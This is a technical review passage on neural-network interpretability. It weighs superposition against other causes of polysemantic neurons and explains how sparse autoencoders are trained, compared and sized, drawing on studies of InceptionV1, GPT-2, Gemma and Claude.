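In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made it hard for the later layers to learn well, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look even worse. He retrained the network with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

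This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main cause in that layer. If the old network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have had the same problem.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for specific cars. A shortage of neurons therefore seemed to make features coarser instead of forcing unrelated features to share a neuron.

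The coarse car neuron doesn't rule out superposition by itself. Different kinds of car have a lot in common, and the toy model also merges features that tend to occur together when it has very little room. The small networks didn't start combining cars with unrelated things, which is stronger evidence against superposition. The strength of that evidence depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is unrelated, and on whether he would have noticed unrelated meanings among the weaker activations.

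An image classifier may also need less superposition than a language model. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons. A language model has to handle far more names, phrases and facts than that, and most of them are absent from any given text. The toy model stores many features in few dimensions under these same conditions.

### The car feature and the dog neurons

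The original example of superposition also comes from InceptionV1. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and published it the following year in *Zoom In*, an essay arguing that researchers could understand a network by studying its neurons and the connections between them. A car-detecting neuron seemed to connect to many neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

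Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. He thinks the connections were ordinary generalization and composition, with the dog neurons using something that the car neuron detected rather than storing the car for later. He says he never saw another such circuit, and as far as he knows, nobody has published a second one with the right shape.

No later part of the network has been found that reads the feature, which is a serious problem for the original interpretation. Storing a feature in superposition is useful only if a later part of the network recovers it, so an example needs to show both steps. The lack of a second published example is weaker evidence, because few people may have looked for one after much of the field moved on to learned dictionaries.

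Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" example from language models has a similar gap, because they didn't find a later layer that uses the sum of the three neurons. Finding one would make the case for superposition much stronger. If later neurons instead used each of the three for some property that "social security" shares with the other phrases, that would favour generalization.

### The softmax linear unit

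The retrained InceptionV1 wasn't the first sign that architecture affects how readable neurons are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in a language model's MLP layers in order to make the neurons cleaner. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting much larger shares. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It therefore preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron and weakens a feature spread over many.

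With this change alone, the models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Performance recovered when the researchers followed SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size.

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, using 60 neurons from each model. Raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, and with 60 neurons per model, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

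In making neurons cleaner, SoLU may have hidden other features. LayerNorm rescales its input, so a pattern that SoLU has made small can become large again. In an informal, unblinded check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The team later became more pessimistic about the main result as well, because how interpretable a neuron's strong activations are turned out to be a poor guide to whether the neuron is monosemantic in general.

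Discouraging spread-out features made the models perform worse, and performance recovered once those features could get through again. Elhage and colleagues treated this as moderate evidence for superposition. But they had originally added LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training may explain part of the recovery.

In the retrained InceptionV1, by contrast, changes meant to improve learning produced cleaner neurons. Poor learning explains that result better than a necessary trade-off between clean neurons and performance does. The SoLU result is still a reason for caution about the 99–100% figure, because a layer can look clean in its strong activations while weaker ones carry other features.

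### Weighing the causes in language models

Cammarata's case against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1, where he changed the architecture, varied the size and looked for the missing reader. For language models, he relies more on examples and preliminary audits. These show that many neurons have related meanings, but they don't show that superposition is absent.

Some evidence that limited room affects how finely neurons divide features comes from language models. Elhage and colleagues found that a smaller SoLU model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. This resembles the car neurons in InceptionV1. But Elhage's team designed SoLU to produce neurons with one clear meaning, so ordinary language models may behave differently.

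In the early layers of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases. Superposition remains more plausible there, because it is hard to see what chain of small steps would connect all the phrases. Some pairs of meanings may have a simpler explanation, because a neuron can respond to one word in two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa note that earlier studies of superposition and its alternatives didn't check whether the inputs shared a word.

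Several causes can also act on the same neuron. If a layer has too few neurons for its features, some features might have to share a neuron. The layer's starting weights might affect which features share, and each feature might then branch into related meanings. Evidence for branching therefore doesn't rule out superposition in the same layer.

| Cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
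| Superposition | Smaller layers mix more unrelated features, and forcing neurons to be clean harms performance | Find a later neuron that reads a feature from a group of shared neurons |
| Rotation | There are no more features than neurons, and readings stay exact when features occur together | Look for coordinates at right angles that separate every feature |
| Chance | Some neurons are idle while others are shared, and the pairs change between training runs | Retrain from new random weights, or copy a shared neuron while removing an idle one |
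| Branching | Each new meaning is close to an earlier one, and smaller networks have broader neurons | Follow the neuron through training and compare its meanings with random pairs |
| Architecture | Readability changes when size and training data stay the same | Change one component, retrain, and check weak activations as well as strong ones |

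## How to learn a sparse dictionary of features

If a model stores features along directions that mix many neurons, describing its neurons one at a time won't find those features. Dictionary learning searches for the directions. Given a large set of vectors, it looks for a long list of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this method, under the name sparse coding, on small patches of photographs. It mostly found short edges at different angles, which resemble what some cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors and found that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "bank", is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense. For language models, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which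 learns a dictionary, whose items are called latents, and a quick rule for choosing which latents to use for a new vector.

### Collecting activations

A researcher first chooses a layer and a site within it. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. A dictionary for the MLP output covers what that layer's MLP adds, while one for the residual stream covers everything accumulated there up to that point.

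The researcher then runs the model on a lot of text and records one vector per token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the full set would take about 4 terabytes. Training can only find features that occur in the text. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues therefore had the models respond to real user prompts and continued training the dictionaries on those conversations.

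Some vectors are best left out of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drops the marker at the start of each text and any vector more than ten times as long as a reference length. At the same relative error, a vector ten times longer adds a hundred times as much squared error, so a few such vectors could dominate training. McDougall and colleagues also rescale each site's activations to a standard average size, which lets them use similar settings for every layer.

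The researcher also has to choose the number of latents and roughly how many of them should be active on each token. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. A dictionary with a million latents for a layer of 4,096 dimensions has over 8 billion weights, about as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad latents into narrower ones.

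### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation vector x into one value for each latent, and the decoder uses these values to rebuild the vector:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·(x − b) + β_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here e_i is the direction along which the encoder reads latent i, and d_i is the direction that the decoder adds for it. The vector b is a baseline shared by all latents, and β_i is a bias for latent i. Most values f_i should be zero. The original loss has two terms:

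L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the values f_i, and a larger λ makes fewer latents active. Each d_i usually has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

This loss does not measure meaning or how later layers use the activations. The method relies on the assumption that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few directions will contain the model's own features.

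Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms that are better than an SAE at finding a sparse sum. They chose the SAE partly because it can train on billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself couldn't extract. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the model.

### One encoding by hand

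Take a dictionary with three latents in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.28, 0.96) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the encoder reads along the same directions, and b and the biases are zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then x = (1, 0). The three readings are

e₁·x = 1, e₂·x = 0.28, e₃·x = −0.6

The ReLU removes the negative reading, which leaves the values 1, 0.28 and 0. The reconstruction is

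x̂ = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.28 × (0.28, 0.96) ≈ (1.08, 0.27)

The second latent is active although its feature is absent, because its direction overlaps with the first. A bias of −0.3 on every latent switches it off, but also lowers the first latent's value to 0.7. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe this as a general problem with ReLU: it uses one bias both to decide whether a latent is active and to set its value. The last two rows of the table show rules that separate these decisions:

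| Rule | Values of the latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1, 0.28, 0 | (1.08, 0.27) | 0.08 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.3 | 0.7, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0) | 0.09 |
| Keep readings above 0.3 unchanged | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Keep only the largest reading | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |

### Replacing the penalty

The L1 penalty makes the problem worse, because it rewards low values even when no other latent interferes. Suppose a feature has strength c, and a single latent with the right direction represents it with value f. The loss is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at

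f = c − λ/2

If λ is 0.4, shrinkage reduces a feature of strength 1 to 0.8 and one of strength 0.3 to 0.1, and it sets anything below 0.2 to zero.

An L0 penalty, which penalizes the number of active latents, avoids this shrinkage. The loss is then (c − f)² plus λ if the latent is active. The best value of f is exactly c if c² is above λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.04, a feature of strength below 0.2 is still set to zero, but a feature of strength 1 keeps the value 1. Training is difficult because it works by making small changes to the weights that reduce the loss. A small change usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so the penalty doesn't indicate which direction to change the weights.

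**TopK** drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, used it on GPT-2 and GPT-4. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning the penalty coefficient λ. But every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a full stop or a word in a legal argument.

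**BatchTopK** relaxes TopK's limit of k latents per token. It keeps the n × k largest latent activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. During training, whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces this rule with a fixed threshold, the average across batches of the smallest value kept in each. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the model's activations better than TopK.

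**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an L0 penalty. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a single token, but it changes the average loss over many tokens because some readings lie close to the threshold. Their method estimates this change from readings in a narrow window around the threshold. If keeping those readings reduces the squared error by less than the penalty λ per reading, training raises the threshold. Otherwise, training lowers it.

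On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better, without sorting the readings. Both methods produced a few latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and were harder to interpret. A JumpReLU dictionary of 131,000 latents had fewer than 80 of these.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, list results for all four types on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

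| Type | Latents active per token | Variance reconstructed | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 469 | 81.6% | 74% |
| TopK | 334 | 85.9% | 87% |
| BatchTopK | 339 | 85.9% | 77% |
| JumpReLU | 305 | 85.5% | 71% |

The L1 version needs more latents and still reconstructs less. The other three are too similar in reconstruction to choose between them on that basis, and all four did almost equally well when a classifier used a few latents to detect a named property. TopK is the easiest to set up, while BatchTopK suits text in which some tokens need many more latents than others. JumpReLU makes it easy to penalise particular latents because each has its own threshold. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for all of Gemma Scope 2, with an extra penalty on latents that are active too often. They also replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that grows with the square of the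 distance from a target number of active latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they combined this with nested (Matryoshka) training to reduce absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one activates instead.

All these variants still penalise errors of the same size equally, even though some errors affect the model's output much more than others. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a short final stage of training for a few of their dictionaries, in which they put the reconstruction back into the model and also penalised any change in the model's predictions.

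### Latents that never activate

Training on a token barely changes a latent that is inactive on it. A latent that is inactive on every token can stay that way permanently, and researchers call it *dead*. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and pointed their encoder directions at vectors that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. In a finished dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 were still inactive on all of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

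*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. To revive dead latents, it adds a loss that trains them to reconstruct the error the active latents leave. Almost none were dead by the end of training.

Dead latents remain a serious problem in some networks. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports that 50–95% of latents go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. It traces this to a few activation coordinates that are large on every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 100 and the others are around 1. A latent whose encoder direction has −0.1 in that coordinate gets −10 from it on every input, and the other coordinates will rarely offset that, so the latent is dead before training begins. Subtracting the average activation first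 would remove this offset.

Researchers label the remaining latents with the same kinds of automated descriptions and tests they use for neurons. The tests have the same weaknesses for latents, including a tendency to miss rare meanings.

### The demonstrations of 2023 and 2024

Experiments on the one-layer model with 512 neurons persuaded many researchers that dictionary latents could be easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of the model's MLP activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary with 4,096 latents. The blinded rater who had scored the neurons also scored latents. The rater saw text from across each latent's range of values, not only its strongest examples, and scored each part of the range separately. The median latent scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

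The rater was one of the paper's authors and scored only 162 latents and neurons, but an automated test also favored the latents. Claude read a description of when a latent or neuron was active and judged which next tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One of the latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to it. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from different random weights, and its dictionary contained a very similar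 latent. They picked this example because Arabic script is easy to check by computer, so it illustrates a good latent rather than a typical one.

To measure how much the dictionary left out, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction. This raised the loss 21% as much as removing the MLP entirely did, so by this measure the dictionary accounted for 79% of the MLP's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents accounted for 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because each further gain may require many more latents than the last.

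It wasn't obvious that a method that worked on a tiny one-layer model would also work on the models people used. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4. One of the Claude latents responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When the researchers held this latent at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers about other things. This showed that the latent's direction could control the model's output, but not that the model uses it in the same way on ordinary text.

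### When a dictionary recovers the true features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a learned dictionary against, so theorists assume that activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions. They then ask whether training an SAE would find those directions.

Even then, the activations don't determine a unique dictionary. The 2025 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* lists three ambiguities. The order of the features is arbitrary. So is their scale, since doubling a direction and halving its values gives the same activations. More importantly, one feature may be equivalent to a positive combination of several others, so a dictionary can replace it with narrower features and still fit the data perfectly. The paper's definition of recovery allows such splitting, so a proof of recovery in this sense doesn't tell us whether to define a feature as broadly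 as "dog" or as narrowly as "poodle".

Two ICLR 2026 papers define recovery of the true features differently, so their results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, require the correct value for every feature on every input, and show that standard SAEs generally fail to achieve this unless the features are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues require only the correct directions, and prove that a modified SAE recovers them all.

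### Correct directions with wrong values

Cui and colleagues analyse an SAE that reads and writes along the same directions and has no biases and no sparsity penalty. The true features are independent and equally common. Their directions form opposite pairs or polygons, like those in the toy model of superposition. Under these assumptions, a dictionary made up of exactly the true directions minimises the reconstruction error. The values can still be wrong, as in two examples with three features in two dimensions:

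| Arrangement | True values | SAE's values |
|---|---|---|
| One feature alone, two in an opposite pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Triangle | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the first example, the strongest feature drops to second place because the features with values 1.0 and 0.8 lie in opposite directions and cancel to 0.2. True values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector, so neither the model's later layers nor any method that uses only this vector could tell the two cases apart.

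Part of the error in the second example comes from the SAE. Equal amounts of all three features in a triangle cancel out, so the vector is the same as for the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search for the sparsest explanation would find the two features with nonzero values, but the SAE finds only one.

If features are so rare that two are almost never present together, these errors vanish and the true directions are the only best solution. Language models don't meet this condition, since the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 use 10 to 150 latents per token. That may matter less than it seems, because two rare, independent features in an opposite pair seldom occur together.

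A bigger limitation is that the proof for sparse features requires every overlap between directions to be zero or negative. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this, so the proof can cover 8,192 features in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, but not a million. Cui and colleagues went beyond this limit in a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them.

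To fix this, they weight the squared error so that errors count more in coordinates that seem monosemantic and less in coordinates where features interfere. They use each coordinate's variance as a rough guide to how monosemantic it is. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average score of automated descriptions from about 76% to 80%, with gains in all 12 layers. The higher score shows that the latents became easier to describe, but they may be no closer to the true features. The method also assumes that some coordinates are more monosemantic than others, which is plausible for neurons but less so for the residual stream, whose coordinates are close to arbitrary.

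### Matching how often a feature occurs

Chen and colleagues look at how often each latent is active. In simulations with known features, they used the biases to control this rate and checked which features the latents learned. A latent learned a feature cleanly when its rate p was in a band starting at the feature's own frequency f:

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and ≲ ignores constants and logarithmic factors. A latent that is active less often than the feature must miss some of its occurrences, while one active far more often responds to many inputs without the feature, which blur the latent's direction. For a feature present on one token in 10,000, the band runs from 0.01% to about 1% in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, its upper limit would be 0.2%.

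The band narrows when the number of features exceeds roughly d², where d is the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues expect narrow bands in real models because real models have many more features than dimensions. But by their formula, a layer of 4,096 dimensions would need around 17 million features before the band narrowed. Matching the rates may therefore be easier in large models than they suggest.

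They prove that training succeeds under these conditions:

- the feature directions are random
- exactly s features are present on each input, chosen at random and, in the simplest version, equally strong
- all latents have the same target rate p, which lies within the band
- the number of latents is at least about p^(−s) times the number of features.

With three features per input and a rate of 1%, the last condition requires a million latents per feature, and this number grows exponentially with s. In the simulations, four latents per feature were enough to recover most features at suitable rates, so training seems to need far fewer than the proof requires. The proof still gives no practical guarantee for a language model, where dozens of features may be present at once and some are much more common than others.

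Group Bias Adaptation, a training method based on this result, handles both common and rare features by dividing the latents into groups with different target activation rates. The first group might have a target of 10%, the next 5%, and so on. During training, the method regularly lowers the bias of any latent that exceeds its target and raises the bias of latents that are almost never active.

In one simulation, half the inputs had 3 features and half had 20. TopK recovered 98% of the feature directions accurately when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23% when it kept 50. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of them with a wide range of target rates, but only 4% with badly chosen ones. On the Gemma 2 2B layer from the earlier comparison, the method reconstructed 90.2% of the variance with 309 latents active per token, and 97% of its latents were in use.

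These are the best figures for reconstruction and latent use in that comparison, but they don't show that the latents are the true features. Chen and colleagues also trained dictionaries repeatedly on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each time from different random weights. If training reliably found a single set of true directions, most latents should have reappeared in every run. On average, only 0.37% of latents had a close match in another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK.

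## Choosing how many features the dictionary has

A dictionary's size, N, and the number of latents active on each token, k, together determine how finely it defines features, because the average latent is active on a fraction k/N of tokens. With 50 latents active per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,000 is active on one token in 320. In a dictionary of a million, it is active on one token in 20,000, so it has to represent something much narrower.

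Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. Five of them show the pattern:

| Latents | Active per token | Average latent is active on | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 1 token in 22 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1 in 72 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1 in 280 | 1.46 |
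| 49,152 | 42 | 1 in 1,160 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1 in 2,240 | 1.14 |

In dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents, the number active per token hardly changes with size, so the average latent is active less often, almost in inverse proportion to the size of the dictionary. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, though the last doubling lowers it by only 6%. There is no obvious size at which to stop, and the size of the dictionary doesn't show how many features GPT-2 Small has. Shi and colleagues warn that a dictionary can score well on the usual tests while splitting one of the model's features into several latents.

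### How latents split

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for their one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for Base64 strings, which was active on all their tokens. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. They called this *feature splitting*.

One of the three latents in the middle dictionary preferred letters and another preferred digits. The difference matters for prediction because neighbouring digits in a Base64 string usually form a single token. A digit token is therefore usually followed by something else, and the digit latent gives other digits less support. The third latent reflected a distinction nobody had thought to look for. It had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text, such as "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

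The smallest dictionary also had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The largest had separate latents for "the" in narrower subjects, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely and one for abstract algebra that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Splitting can also explain latents that look like mistakes. Several latents in small dictionaries were each active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seemed odd because a model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction. The single "P" latent probably combined these into one.

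Each of these latents can look monosemantic, whatever the size of its dictionary. "Base64" describes one latent well, and "digits in Base64" describes another. Both descriptions would easily pass a test against random text, so such a test can't determine how specific a latent is, just as it can't for a neuron.

When Bricken and colleagues linked latents with similar activations across the three dictionaries, some latents split and others merged as the dictionaries grew, so the levels don't form a strict tree. They still conjectured that there is an ideal set of true features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a dictionary of unlimited size would find it. If they are right, a small dictionary is a useful summary of the same features, and its exact size matters less.

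### A general concept and its eight species

A sparsity penalty can remove a general concept from the dictionary. Suppose 8% of texts mention an animal, and each of these texts mentions only one of eight equally common species. The model's activations contain a part that all animals share and a part specific to the species.

The cost of recording whether a latent is active can be measured in bits. If a latent is active with probability p, this takes an average of

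H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per text. For an "animal" latent, H(0.08) is 0.40. For one species, H(0.01) is 0.081, so recording all eight separately costs 0.65. The "animal" latent is cheaper, but it loses the species. Choosing among eight species takes 3 bits, and the choice comes up in 8% of texts, so the loss is 0.24 bits per text.

| Latents | How they are recorded | Active per text | Bits per text |
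|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | One yes or no | 0.08 | 0.40, species lost |
| Eight species | Eight separate answers | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Animal and eight species | Nine separate answers | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Animal and eight species | Animal first, then eight answers if it is active | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Animal and eight species | Animal first, then a 3-bit species number | 0.16 | 0.64 |

A penalty on the number of active latents is the same for one "animal" latent as for eight species latents, because only one species latent is active at a time. The species latents reconstruct the activations better, so training favours them once the dictionary has room. Keeping the "animal" latent as well would double the number of active latents without improving the reconstruction, because each species latent can include what all animals share. Training therefore drops the "animal" latent, even if later layers use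 that general concept.

Counting bits gives a less definite answer. If every latent needs its own yes or no, the dictionary with only species uses the fewest bits of those that keep all the information. If the species is instead recorded as a 3-bit number, the dictionary with both levels uses very slightly fewer. But the dictionary with only species also needs 0.64 bits if we record whether any species is active and then which one. Under the best possible code, the two dictionaries tie because they carry the same information, so any preference between them comes from the choice of code.

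### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing dictionaries by counting bits in this way. Imagine sending a friend the model's activations, to within an agreed error. The friend already has the decoder, so for each token you send only which latents are active and their values. The best dictionary is the one with the shortest messages. If L₀ latents are active out of N, and each value takes B bits, the length is at most about

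L₀ (B + log₂ N)

because naming one of N latents takes log₂ N bits. More latents make each name longer, and this puts a price on splitting that the sparsity penalty lacks.

For a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 active per token and 7 bits per value, the formula gives about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active for any given text. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits that identify the latent. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits. The GPT-2 dictionary still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three methods that loses information.

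In one experiment, researchers trained dictionaries of various sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. When many latents were active, they were small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest messages came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. This result is appealing because most people would probably describe a digit by its strokes.

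Description length can also discourage *composed* latents, which stand for a combination of features. Suppose 10% of images contain something blue and 10% contain a square. A dictionary could have a latent for each. It could instead have three: one for blue without a square, one for a square without blue, and one for both. The three-latent version always has fewer latents active on average, but it needs fewer bits only if the two features often occur together:

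| Images with both | Two latents: active, bits | Three latents: active, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 0.20, 0.94 | 0.19, 0.95 |
| 8% (closely related) | 0.20, 0.94 | 0.12, 0.69 |

In the unrelated case, sparsity favours the composed latent and description length narrowly rejects it.

Someone has to choose the acceptable error before comparing dictionaries by message length. With 7 bits per value, the formula gives messages of about 580 bits for Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary and 1,040 for their largest, but the smallest dictionary's error is more than twice as large. If the error has to be below 1.2, only the largest qualifies. Bricken and colleagues had also tried choosing dictionaries by the total information in the dictionary and the data. That total didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and dictionaries with hundreds of active latents sometimes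 scored well because their errors were low.

Description length is therefore a sensible way to compare dictionaries that have the same error and use the same code, but it doesn't determine how much detail is worth keeping.

### Testing whether a right size exists

Leask and colleagues tested more directly whether a dictionary has a right size. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A small dictionary could be complete if larger ones only divided its latents more finely. If a large enough dictionary found the true features, its latents should not break down further.

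*Stitching* tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents into it from another dictionary. Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one should improve the reconstruction if the latent carries information that the smaller one lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has a similar latent, the addition counts the same information twice and increases the error. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, adding a latent tended to improve the reconstruction if the cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest existing latent's was below about 0.7, and to worsen it if the similarity was higher.

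By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43%, were new compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary's error is 18% lower, so the new latents account for about half the difference. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent. When that latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

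So the smaller dictionary was missing things, but it is less clear how many of the 657 latents represent new subjects. A latent for poodles could have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the latent for dogs and so count as new under this rule, even though "dog" is a large part of its direction. The rule also depends on the model, since Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries.

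Training noise alone doesn't explain the result, since 94% of latents in one GPT-2 dictionary had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Chen and colleagues found far less agreement between repeated runs, but they used a different model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and training method, so it's hard to say which level of agreement is more typical.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To see whether they broke down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, involved meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy,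 German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system involved meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Many of the meta-latents resembled latents that a small dictionary had learned directly from GPT-2's activations. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

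The meta-SAE is good evidence that narrow latents share parts with broader ones, but weaker evidence that the parts are more fundamental. It explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest may be important, because "famous German scientist, capital E" does not pick out Einstein by itself. The quiz was also an easy test, since the other four answers were random latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest another reason that similar features would have similar directions, since they should have similar effects on the model's output. The Einstein latent could overlap with "scientist" for that reason, even if the model represents Einstein as a single unit.

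Leask and colleagues' evidence suggests that none of the dictionaries they tried was both complete and atomic. They studied two fairly small models and did not study the very large dictionaries that other groups have trained. They leave open the possibility that canonical units exist and that another method could find them.

### Features that lie on curves

Splitting might also continue without end because some features aren't single directions. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. A circle needs two dimensions, so a dictionary of single directions can only approximate it in pieces.

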